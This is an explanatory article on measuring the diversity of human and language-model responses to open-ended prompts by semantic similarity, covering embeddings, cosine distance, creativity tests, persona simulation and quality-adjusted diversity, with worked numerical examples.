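# Measuring the Diversity of Human and Machine Responses by Semantic Similarity

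## What it means for a population's answers to be diverse

An open-ended prompt is a question or instruction with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a story about the sea. People's answers to the same prompt vary, and so do those of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Measuring diversity by semantic similarity means scoring how close each pair of answers is in meaning, then using those scores to calculate how varied the whole set is. Researchers have mostly used this method to compare people with models. Most comparisons so far have found that the models' answers are more alike than people's, but researchers still disagree about how much more and why.

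Suppose five people and five models each name one use for a brick, and a judge rates every answer for originality from 1 (everybody thinks of it) to 5 (hardly anybody does). The answers and ratings below are invented.

| People's answers | Rating | Models' answers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 1 | Heat it in the oven, wrap it in a towel and warm a bed with it | 4 |
| Bookend | 1 | Leave it by the fire, then slip it under the blankets | 4 |
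| Weight to hold cabbage under brine | 3 | A hot-water bottle without the water: bake it and wrap it in flannel | 4 |
| Step for reaching a high shelf | 2 | Warm it on the stove and put it at the foot of the bed | 4 |
| Tool for breaking a car window in an emergency | 3 | Grind it up and mix the powder with oil to make red paint | 5 |

Individually, the models' answers score higher, averaging 4.2 against 2.0 for the people's. But four of the models' five answers are the same idea, a bed warmer, so six of the ten possible pairs name the same use. No two of the people's answers do. The models therefore give only two different uses for a brick, both good, compared with five duller ones from the people.

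Individual originality is how far one response lies from its prompt or from common answers, while diversity is a property of the whole group of responses. Neither determines the other. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), a study of 73 websites that students built with the same AI tool, gives the example of one outlier among ninety-nine near-duplicates, where the outlier is highly unusual but the population is hardly diverse.

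A response's originality depends on what it is compared with. Boussioux and colleagues score each website by its average distance from the other 72, so the average score over all the sites is the average distance between sites, which is a measure of diversity. In their hundred-item case, if the 99 duplicates are at distance 0 from each other and distance 1 from the outlier, the outlier scores 1, each duplicate scores 1/99, and the average is 0.02. Originality and diversity differ in the brick example because the judge compared each answer with what people usually say about bricks, rather than with the other four answers.

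Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, at the Wharton School, found a real case similar to the brick example when they reanalysed experiments in which people had invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine participants independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while the ideas from people who worked without ChatGPT were all different. Across five experiments, diversity was significantly lower with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* notes that participants often typed similar prompts, so some of the sameness may come from the users, and that one experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, perhaps because its task left little room for variety.

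For some purposes, the answers matter as a group. A company looking for a new product needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest, so it benefits more from varied ideas than from a good average. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from students with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by customers' stated intent to buy, but they were less diverse as a set.

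### Response sets, content and form

A response set is all the responses collected from one population to one prompt. The term comes from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020). A population is any group whose variability an investigator wants to estimate. It can be a sample of people, several models, or one model sampled many times. The brick table contains two response sets, one from each population. Because every response in a set answers the same prompt, differences between prompts cannot be mistaken for differences between respondents.

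Responses can differ in content (the ideas, claims or images they contain) or in form (wording, grammar, length, layout and tone). Tevet and Berant illustrate this with two sets of replies to somebody who has missed the first twenty minutes of something and asks what happened. One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The other includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Both sets vary in form, but the replies in the second all mean that little happened. The four bed warmers also vary in form but share the same content, and a program that only counted shared words would rate them as fairly diverse.

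### Embeddings and the cosine

To compare meanings automatically, researchers turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced one of the models that made this practical for whole sentences. The model is based on BERT, an earlier language model that had to read two sentences together to judge their similarity. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences with BERT took about 50 million runs and 65 hours. The newer model reads each sentence once and then compares the embeddings, which took about five seconds.

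The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one draws them as arrows from a common origin. For lists u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the arrow's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the working. Let one bed-warmer answer have the embedding (3, 4), another (4, 3), and the bookend answer (4, −3).

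- The two bed warmers: the products sum to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each arrow has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.
- The first bed warmer and the bookend: 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the arrows stand at right angles.
- The second bed warmer and the bookend: 4×4 + 3×(−3) = 7, and 7 / 25 = 0.28.

Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes none of these results, because the cosine depends on direction, not length. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, which gives 0.04, 1 and 0.72 for the three pairs. The simplest summary of the set is the mean pairwise distance, (0.04 + 1 + 0.72) / 3, or about 0.59.

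The cosine similarity of two answers depends on the embedding model and reflects their form as well as their content, so a cosine of 0.96 does not mean that they share 96% of their meaning. Boussioux and colleagues decline to present their scores as percentages of the similarity a person would see. They had not yet checked the scores against people's judgments of pairs of websites, and their embedding model is usually evaluated on natural images, which are unlike long full-page screenshots.

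### One model, several models, many people

Papers on this subject report at least three kinds of variation, which are easy to confuse. An investigator can compare one model's repeated answers to the same question (variation within a model), the answers of different models (variation between models), or the answers of different people. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, call sameness within a model "intra-model repetition" and sameness between models "inter-model homogeneity".

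*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), a test of models on marketing tasks, drew ten responses from each model for each prompt. Its scores are average cosine distances over pairs of responses. The score within a model covers the 45 different pairs among its ten responses, and the score between two models covers the 100 pairs with one response from each.

The two averages can be completely different. If distance is 0 for the same idea and 1 for different ideas, and one model always answers "bed warmer" while another always answers "bookend", the mean distance is 0 within each model and 1 between them. Pooling five answers from each gives 45 pairs, 25 of which contain one answer from each model, so the pool has a mean distance of 0.56 although neither model varies its answers. If both models instead pick at random from the same ten uses, any two answers have a 90% chance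 of differing, whether or not they come from the same model, so pooling adds no diversity.

Which of these cases is closer to the truth is an empirical question. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, asked models from three companies for lists of 200 dates in world history and counted the events they shared. Two ChatGPT lists shared an average of 18 events in 100, while a ChatGPT list and one from Google's Gemini shared 14, so changing the model added only a little variety. Terwiesch and colleagues report more encouraging results. Pooling product ideas across vendors was one of several techniques that brought diversity almost up to the human level. They also found that newer models were more diverse than older ones, though still less diverse than people.

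Sampling one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for sampling many people. Researchers often assume that a *temperature* of 1.0, the setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its choices over possible next words, gives human-like variety. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares how people and a model interpret words such as "only". At that setting, the model returned identical ratings every time in the conditions with "only". Temperature can only spread out the probability a model already has. If one answer has 98% of it, fifty draws will produce a different answer about once. The paper concludes that runs of a model show noise around one fixed judgment, whereas people differ in their interpretations. That conclusion fits a rating task well but seems too strong for a request such as naming uses for a brick, where one model may produce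 several quite different answers.

Giving the model a different persona for each run does not close the gap either, at least in the one careful attempt, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026). Dong and Yakura asked people to write metaphors, then prompted three models with personas built from the same people's age, education, first language and other traits. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human one, and the best reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI. Raising the temperature increased diversity up to a limit, and in the one configuration that exceeded that limit, about one word in seven was gibberish.

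A single answer from a model may be a fluke. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) splits the variation in models' scores by source. For originality, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36%, and repeated sampling of the same model for about 11%. For fluency (the number of ideas produced), repeated sampling accounted for 34%. These figures describe variation in scores, not in meaning, and two answers with the same score can have nothing in common, but relying on a single sample is risky when measuring meaning too.

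Human samples normally contain one answer per person, so their diversity reflects both lasting differences between people and whatever each person happened to think of that day. The closest machine equivalent is one answer from each of many models. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) made roughly this comparison with 102 people and seven models.

### The story-writing experiment of 2024

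Much of the concern about sameness goes back to an experiment that Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They studied people aided by a model, who are a different population from models answering alone. They recruited 293 writers online in the United Kingdom and asked each for an eight-sentence story, suitable for teenagers and young adults, about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. By random assignment, 95 writers worked unaided, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales without knowing which writers had had help.

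Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Ratings of usefulness, which covered such things as whether a publisher might develop the story, rose by 3.7% and 9.0% respectively. The gains were largest for writers who had scored low on a prior creativity test and small for those who had scored high.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity as the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of all the other stories in its condition, multiplied by 100. Scores rose by 0.871 points when writers had one idea available and by 0.718 when they had five. These increases are small on a scale of 0 to 100, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.10-point range of the unaided stories' scores. That range is an unreliable basis for comparison because it depends only on the two most extreme stories. Some convergence is also to be expected, because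 GPT-4 generated every idea on a given topic from the same one-line prompt, which writers could not change. The aided stories were about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were.

Doshi and Hauser compared the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the tool but the stories as a group become less diverse. The experiment is now out of date as a measurement of AI, because GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model when they ran it and many others have followed.

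Later work on people using AI found the same pattern. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. They report effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. People with AI help were somewhat more creative than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86).

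The effect depends on how people use the help, though. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, writers who took metaphors from a model had metaphors more similar to the rest of their group's, by 0.036 in cosine similarity. Writers who came up with their own metaphors and had the model polish only the explanations showed no detectable change. But when Dong and Yakura embedded the metaphors and explanations together, the polished group's responses were more similar to one another than the unaided group's, by 0.046. The polished group's ideas had stayed varied while their wording converged, so someone who looked only at the combined score would have wrongly concluded that the writers were thinking alike.

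### The steps of a measurement

An investigator first chooses the prompts and the populations, and collects a set of responses from each population to each prompt. The investigator then measures the similarity of every pair of responses, usually from embeddings, and checks that the scores reflect content rather than form. Next, the investigator reduces the pairwise scores to one number per population and compares it with a baseline, the similarity expected if the claimed effect were absent. Finally, the investigator tests whether the populations differ by more than chance would produce. This test must account for each response appearing in many pairs.

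## Choosing the prompts, the people and the models

Every diversity score depends on which prompts the investigator used, which people and models answered them, and which answers the investigator included. Each choice can widen or narrow the measured gap between people and models.

### Three creativity tests

Researchers who compare people with models often borrow open-ended tests that psychologists were using long before chatbots existed. Wenger and Kenett, for instance, gave the three tests below to 102 people and seven models.

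In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list uses for a common object such as a brick. Raters then score flexibility (how many distinct kinds of use), originality (how rare each use is in the sample) and fluency (how many uses). *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) points out several problems with this scoring. People who list more uses are more likely to hit on a rare one. A bricklayer and a lawyer will think of different uses. Rarity also changes over time. Using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was once a rare answer, but within a decade it was among the most common.

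Forward Flow measures how far a chain of free associations travels. Gray, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Forward Flow*, gave participants a seed word and 19 blanks. In each blank, participants wrote the next word that the previous one brought to mind, and nobody told them to be creative. A word's score is its average semantic distance from all the words before it, and the chain's forward flow is the average of those scores:

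forward flow = (s₂ + s₃ + … + sₙ) / (n − 1), where sᵢ = (D(i,1) + D(i,2) + … + D(i,i−1)) / (i − 1)

Here D(i,j) is the distance between words i and j. Take the chain "candy, store, warehouse, forklift", with invented distances:

- Store is 0.6 from candy, so it scores 0.6.
- Warehouse is 0.9 from candy and 0.5 from store, so it scores 0.7.
- Forklift is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 from the three earlier words, so it scores 0.8.

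The chain's forward flow is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7. A chain such as "candy, sugar, delicious, yummy" would score lower because its words stay close in meaning to "candy".

Olson and colleagues devised the Divergent Association Task to avoid the scoring problems of the Alternative Uses Task. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program keeps the first seven valid words, averages the cosine distance over their 21 pairs and multiplies by 100. People score about 78 on average and usually finish in a minute and a half. A score under 50 often means someone misunderstood the instructions and named opposites, such as day and night.

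All three tests score one respondent at a time, so the usual scores do not measure a population's diversity. A model that returned the same seven unrelated nouns on each of 100 runs could score 78 every time, although the distance between its runs would be 0. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* distinguishes between responses' distance from the prompt word and their distance from one another, but the second distance covers only one participant's answers.

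Small changes to the instructions can also affect scores. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave each of 14 models the Divergent Association Task 100 times, with two prompts that differed only in whether they named the test. Naming it raised the models' average from the 53rd percentile of human scores to the 60th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from the 49th to the 78th, while a small DeepSeek model fell from the 33rd to the 23rd. Rewording can also raise the diversity of a whole response set, so people and models should get the same instructions wherever possible.

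### Prompts from real users

Jiang and colleagues wanted prompts that people actually type, so they built Infinity-Chat from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They started with 37,426 English requests to GPT-4, each 15 to 200 characters long and from a conversation with only one user turn. GPT-4o then sorted the requests by whether they allowed more than one good answer, which left 26,070 open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues chose 100 of these for their main experiments after people had checked that they were open-ended.

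The prompts are more varied than those in a creativity test. About 58% are requests for creative content, 24% for an explanation of a concept and 15% for brainstorming, and one prompt can belong to several categories. One is a request for a metaphor about time, and another is for a short description of a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues revised ambiguous prompts for clarity and left out long prompts and longer conversations, so the prompts are not quite raw requests.

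Infinity-Chat contains no human answers, which is its main drawback for comparing people with models. Its participants rated models' answers and chose between pairs of them. An investigator can use the prompts to compare models with each other, but has to recruit people to answer them before claiming that models' answers are more alike than people's.

Natural prompts also leave length and layout open. One model may answer in a sentence and another in a page of bullet points, and both differences will affect an embedding. The creativity tests mostly avoid this. For the Alternative Uses Task, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) limited models to verb phrases of one to five words. It also included a more natural task, a Harry Potter story, and kept only stories of 200 to 250 words from both people and models. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as the investigator reports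 how many stories the filter removed from each population.

Another drawback of a well-known test is that models may have seen it in training. Haase and colleagues found that all 14 models averaged between the 66th and 78th percentiles on the Alternative Uses Task, whereas their averages on the Divergent Association Task ranged from the 23rd to the 82nd. They suggest that the Alternative Uses Task may be over-represented in training data because AI researchers use it so often, or that the Divergent Association Task may be harder for some models. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Using an unfamiliar object alongside the brick would be an easy way to check for an effect of training exposure.

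### Which models, and how many runs of each

There are at least four reasonable ways to put together a machine population, and they answer different questions.

| Machine population | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One model, many runs | How alike are the answers that this model's users get? |
| Many models, one run each | How alike are models if each counts as an individual? |
| One model per developer | Do companies end up with models that give similar answers? |
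| One model, many personas | Can a model stand in for a varied sample of people? |

Replies from several models can vary much more than repeated replies from one model. *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs* (Hao, 2026) had four models reply 100 times to each of 61 messages from online chats between pairs of people solving science problems. When the models were not shown the earlier conversation, replies from the same model had an average cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with between 0.44 and 0.60 for replies from different models.

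All four models came from OpenAI. The three in the GPT-5.4 family resembled one another more than they resembled the older GPT-4o mini, so including several sizes of the same model partly counts the same respondent again. Taking one model per developer reduces this problem but does not make the models independent. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of different models, and one of the highest, 0.82, was between models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These figures are not comparable with Hao's because the prompts and embedding models differ. Taking one model per developer also leaves a very small sample, because there are few leading developers.

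None of these populations quite represents what the public reads, because some models have far more users than others. Suppose three models have 60%, 20% and 20% of all users. The chance that two random users use the same model is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. If the average similarity is 0.77 between answers from the same model and 0.52 between answers from different models, the expected similarity between two users' answers is 0.44 × 0.77 + 0.56 × 0.52 = 0.63. Sampling each model once would give 0.52. The figure weighted by user share is probably better for measuring how similar the answers people read are, though reliable user shares are hard to get.

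### Temperature, system prompts and conversation history

Raising the temperature usually makes a model's answers more varied, but often not by much. At a temperature of 1.0, Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. They then raised the temperature to 2.0 and, to keep the text coherent, excluded words much less likely than the model's top choice. The share fell only to 61%.

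Researchers cannot always set every model to the same temperature. Only one of Hao's four models accepted a temperature setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in Dong and Yakura's metaphor study, accepted nothing above 1.0. Haase and colleagues left every model at its default settings. This is reasonable for a study of what ordinary users receive, because most never change the temperature. A study of what a model can produce needs to test several temperatures and check the responses for gibberish.

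Conversation history can change the content of the replies without changing how much they vary. When Hao gave the models the whole conversation before each message, the new replies had a median similarity of 0.40 to 0.45 with the same model's replies to the message alone, making them roughly as different as replies from another model. But the replies with history were about as similar to one another as the replies without it, with average similarity 0.04 lower for GPT-4o mini and 0.01 higher for GPT-5.4.

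This matters when investigators run one prompt many times in fresh sessions, as they commonly do. Real users have different histories, so the answers they get probably vary more than those from fresh sessions. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message, may have a similar effect. Chatbot products have their own system prompts, which investigators usually leave out when they call the model directly.

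### Simulating a varied sample of people

A persona is a description of a person that the investigator puts in the prompt, hoping the model will answer as that person would. To test this idea, Dong and Yakura recruited 644 writers in March 2026. Of these, 318 were native English speakers and 326 were native speakers of one of 34 other languages. Working alone or with help from GPT-4o, each writer completed "It feels like ___. This is because ___" for four experiences: a boring class, a disgusting food or drink, a terrible film or show, and a messy room.

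Each writer's persona came from a background questionnaire that covered age, native language, income, politics and other traits. Three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b, took on each persona and answered the same four prompts. The score was the similarity score Doshi and Hauser used for stories, but not multiplied by 100. A lower score means the responses are more diverse.

| Pool of metaphors | Average similarity |
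|---|---|
| Non-native speakers working alone | 0.398 |
| Native speakers working alone | 0.421 |
| Writers given ideas by GPT-4o | 0.457 |
| Claude personas, some writing in other languages | 0.528 |
| Claude personas, all in English | 0.559 |
| Qwen personas, all in English | 0.568 |
| GPT-4o mini personas, some writing in other languages | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o mini personas, all in English | 0.698 |

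The best all-English pool reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working alone, which matches the ratio of the two distances, about 0.44 to 0.59. To close the gap, Dong and Yakura took the personas of writers who had used their own language with the AI and had them work in that language too, then translate their metaphors into English. This brought Claude to about 80% on the same calculation. They also raised the temperature of the other two models as far as 2.0, but similarity levelled off at about 0.50, which was 0.04 higher than in the least diverse human pool. Only GPT-4o mini at 2.0 went lower, and more than a quarter of its answers no longer followed the format.

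One objection is that the personas lacked detail. Real people asked about the most disgusting thing they ever ate can remember a particular meal. A persona made of age, income and politics doesn't include any memories of meals, so the model has to invent one, and it may invent much the same one for every persona. Dong and Yakura did not test personas with detailed life histories. Their result is good evidence against simulating a sample from a standard questionnaire, as researchers often do, but weaker evidence that no simulation could work.

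Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, also found personas disappointing. They tested ten open models, each with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on questions such as which colour goes with a word. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question varied the answers more than describing a person did. More varied answers are therefore poor evidence that a model is imitating different people.

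### Differences between individuals, or noise within each one

Murthy and colleagues also argue that variation across a population can be a misleading measure of how much its members' views differ. Suppose people choose red or blue for a word, and the two colours are 60 units apart. In one population, half the people always choose red and the other half always choose blue. In the other, everybody tosses a coin each time. If each person answers once, the answers in both populations are half red and half blue, with an average distance of 30 between people, even though only the first population contains people with different views.

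Asking everybody twice distinguishes the two populations. A person's two answers are always 0 apart in the first population, but in the second they are 30 apart on average, the same as the distance between people. In Murthy and colleagues' human data for 199 words, a person's two answers were generally closer together than answers from different people, so people really did disagree with one another. They also simulated 150 subjects per model and asked each of them twice.

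Their score for a word is the average, over subjects, of the gap between a subject's internal distance and the distance between subjects, divided by √2. People averaged 15.82, and every model scored well below that. The formula has a weakness because it takes the absolute value of each subject's gap before averaging. A coin-tosser's two answers are either 0 or 60 apart, and the distance between subjects is 30, so every coin-tosser has a gap of 30. Both invented populations therefore score 30/√2, or about 21. With only two answers per person, it is safer to report the average distances within and between individuals separately.

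A second task gave less uniform results. People judged which of two animals, or two American politicians, was more similar to a third, and a statistical model estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models were below both figures, although a few matched people, and the models' answers generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

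Anyone measuring diversity should collect at least two answers from some of the people and from every model or persona.

### Finding human answers

Most human samples now come from websites that pay people to do short tasks, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which Dong and Yakura used. The mix of people who sign up affects the measured diversity. In Dong and Yakura's study, non-native speakers working alone produced more diverse metaphors than native speakers did. Among participants who had AI help, non-native speakers who used their own language with the AI produced the most diverse metaphors, though Dong and Yakura treat that comparison as exploratory. A sample of native English speakers from one country may therefore understate how much people vary.

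Different groups can get similar test scores without giving similar answers. Olson and colleagues tested people from 98 countries and found that demographic factors together explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the Divergent Association Task. But two people can both score 78 with entirely different nouns.

Participants' effort also matters. Gray and colleagues excluded people who wrote two or more unusable words, left much of the survey blank or had extreme scores, which often came from repeating the same words. When they compared 52 professional actors with 102 Mechanical Turk workers, 48 of the 154 failed these checks. Removing people who repeat themselves may be justified, but it makes the remaining human sample look more varied, so the same rule has to apply to models.

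A newer problem is that some paid participants may paste in a chatbot's answer. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* told people to write their words without consulting "a dictionary or any other source", but such instructions depend on honesty. Dong and Yakura's survey warned writers the first time they switched browser tabs or windows and ended the session the second time. It ended 65 sessions, 24 of them in the group working without AI. These counts are not an estimate of how many people cheat, because a writer with a chatbot on a phone would have escaped the check, and some who switched tabs may have been reading their email.

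AI-written answers do not always make a human sample look less diverse. Suppose 20% of the answers come from a chatbot, and the average distance is 0.60 between human answers and 0.30 between chatbot answers. In a large sample, 64% of pairs contain two human answers, 32% contain one of each, and 4% contain two chatbot answers.

- If mixed pairs are 0.55 apart, the average is 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.55 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.57, slightly too low.
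- If mixed pairs are 0.80 apart, the average is 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.65, which is too high.

The second case is possible because the chatbot's answers form a cluster far from what people write. This is plausible, since Hao found that models' replies were consistently unlike human replies to the same messages.

Using answers from before chatbots avoids this problem. Hao's human replies date from 2018, and Haase and colleagues compared their models with 8,907 people from Olson and colleagues' study. But if the old answers are online, models may have trained on them. This could make the models look more alike if they learned the same few good answers, or it might make them look more varied if they learned a long list of human answers. Old answers also reflect their time, as the paper clip example shows, and they exist only for prompts used at the time.

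The best old data are unpublished answers. If none are available, the safest option is probably to have people answer a new prompt in a supervised room, which costs more and usually means a smaller and less varied group. Researchers who can afford to use both an old sample and a new one should report the results separately.

### Which answers to keep

Gibberish is usually far in meaning from other responses, including other gibberish, so a model that breaks down can look very diverse. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose measuring "effective semantic diversity", which counts variety only among answers that meet a quality bar. Their simplest version divides the number of different acceptable answers by the total number of answers.

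Suppose two models each give ten uses for a brick. Model A gives four different sensible uses and six strings of nonsense. Model B gives ten sensible answers, but five of them are "doorstop", so there are only six different uses. Let the distance between two answers be 0 if they give the same use and 1 otherwise. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and in 10 of Model B's pairs, both answers are "doorstop".

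| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance over all pairs | 45/45 = 1.00 | 35/45 = 0.78 |
| Different sensible uses, out of all answers | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Average distance, with any pair containing nonsense set to 0 | 6/45 = 0.13 | 35/45 = 0.78 |
| Average distance among sensible answers only | 6/6 = 1.00 | 35/45 = 0.78 |

The models' ranking depends on which score one uses. Shypula and colleagues' pairwise formula for stories works like the third row, but with quality and similarity on continuous scales. Their pairwise formula for computer programs gives a distance of 1 to a pair with one valid and one invalid program, which would raise Model A's score to 30/45, or 0.67. They added pairwise formulas because the proportion of different answers depends on how many answers one collects. For example, a model with only six ideas can score at most 6/100 in a hundred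 tries.

Shypula and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real models. They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further on which answers people prefer. On 100 story prompts, the further-trained models were less diverse by 4.6 standard deviations when quality was ignored, but more diverse by 1.5 when it was counted. On programming tasks, where a program was valid if it ran without errors, preference training produced more duplicates among the valid programs than training on example answers alone, but it also produced so many more valid programs that the total variety was higher.

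Effective diversity suits a user who wants many usable ideas from a fixed number of tries. It is less suitable for deciding whether models think more alike than people do, because it depends on reliability as well as variety. If half the people in a sample misread the instructions and no model does, the models may score higher even though the remaining people had far more ideas. For that question, it is better to compare only acceptable answers, as in the last row of the table, and to report separately how many unacceptable answers each population gave.

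Someone also has to decide which responses are acceptable. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini grade the stories, which is cheap but risky when some of the writers are human. Dong and Yakura tried three models as judges of metaphors and found that their rankings correlated at only 0.31 to 0.38 with those of human raters. Two of the three strongly favoured metaphors written with ideas from AI. A judge with that bias would reject good human answers and could make the human sample look less diverse than it is.

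Another option is to build a quality requirement into the task. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses a version of the Divergent Association Task in which the ten nouns must also relate to a cue word, so a random list of nouns would fail even though it would be very diverse. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "coalition" and "harmony".

Dropping a whole model because it gives too many bad answers can also bias a comparison. Murthy and colleagues left Llama and Tulu out of their colour results for this reason. They wanted to measure how preference training affects diversity, and dropping these models removed two of the five that had not received that training.

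## Measuring how similar two responses are

With the responses collected, the investigator needs a similarity score for every pair. Instruments differ in what they treat as the same, from shared words to a shared idea, so two answers can match on one instrument and differ on another. Here are three invented answers to a request for a metaphor about time:

- Thief: "Time is a thief that steals our days."
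- River: "Time is a river that carries our days."
- Pickpocket: "The years pick our pockets."

The thief and river answers use almost the same sentence to express different ideas. The pickpocket answer repeats the thief answer's idea, that time robs people, in different words. A good measure of content should therefore rate the thief and pickpocket answers as more similar than the thief and river answers.

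The table lists what each instrument returns for a pair of responses and how many model runs it needs to compare 100 one-sentence responses (4,950 pairs).

| Instrument | Result for a pair | Model runs for 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, TF-IDF | Score from 0 to 1 | None |
| Averaged word vectors | Cosine | None, only looking up stored vectors |
| Whole-response embeddings | Cosine | 100 |
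| Sentence-by-sentence matching | Average of the best cosines | 100, one per sentence |
| Entailment in both directions | Same or different | 9,900 |
| Trained classifier, or a language model judging pairs | Same or different | 4,950 |
| Claim matching | Claims in common | At least 100 to extract claims, then about 12 per claim |
| Language-model labels | Same or different label | 100 |

### Shared words

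The simplest method counts the words or n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that two responses share. The thief and river responses share six of their ten different words, an overlap of 0.6, and three of their 11 two-word phrases, or 0.27. The thief and pickpocket responses are closer in meaning, but the method rates them as less similar because they share only one of their 12 different words, "our", and no two-word phrases.

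TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the response, multiplied by ln(N/d), where N is the number of responses and d is how many of them contain the word. Suppose that among 100 responses, 99 contain "time", "is", "a" and "that", so these words weigh almost nothing. "Our" and "river" each appear in 50 responses and weigh 0.69, "carries" appears in 20 and weighs 1.61, and "thief", "steals" and "days" appear in 10 each and weigh 2.30. Thief and river have only "our" and "days" in common among the words that count:

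cosine = (0.69² + 2.30²) / (4.05 × 2.98) = 0.48

The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths. If "the" appears in 50 responses, "years" in 10, and "pick" and "pockets" in two each, thief and pickpocket score 0.02. The weighting reduces the effect of the shared sentence frame, but TF-IDF still does not account for the fact that a pickpocket is a thief.

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) presents a TF-IDF score as a measure of semantic similarity. Mohammadi had two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the base model and one trained further on human preferences, complete the phrase "Grace Hopper was" 200 times each. He plotted sentence embeddings of the completions but calculated the reported similarity from TF-IDF, which gave 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the preference-trained model. The higher score means that the preference-trained model reused more of the same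 distinctive words. It may have repeated the same facts about Hopper or phrased different facts alike, and TF-IDF cannot distinguish between the two. The preference-trained model's completions also formed tighter groups in the embedding plot, so Mohammadi's conclusion may be right, but it helps to check what the program compared when a paper reports "semantic similarity".

Word overlap also cannot distinguish fairly varied sets of responses from very varied ones once the responses share few phrases. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored sets of ten responses using n-grams, embeddings, and a language model that rated diversity on five levels. The n-gram scores were close to their maximum once the model's rating reached 2 or 3, while embedding distance kept rising through all five levels.

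Counting words sometimes works better than embeddings, though. *BenGER* (2026), a test of models on German legal reasoning, compared 45 solutions with reference answers. Three measures of word overlap correlated with human grades at 0.68 to 0.72, while sentence embeddings correlated at only 0.32. The graders used the same reference answers, so some correlation was likely for any reasonable measure. But all the solutions to a legal problem are on the same topic, and the exact legal terms may distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

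### From word vectors to sentence embeddings

Word vectors capture some of a word's meaning. Each vector is a list of numbers that a model gives a word based on the words that usually appear near it, and a response's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Related words such as "years" and "days" can therefore make two responses more similar. But if all the word vectors have length 1 and different words are treated as unrelated, the thief and river responses score 6/8 = 0.75, because six of their eight words are identical, while the thief and pickpocket responses score 1/√(8 × 5) = 0.16. Related words would raise the 0.16 somewhat. Averaging also ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" score exactly 1.

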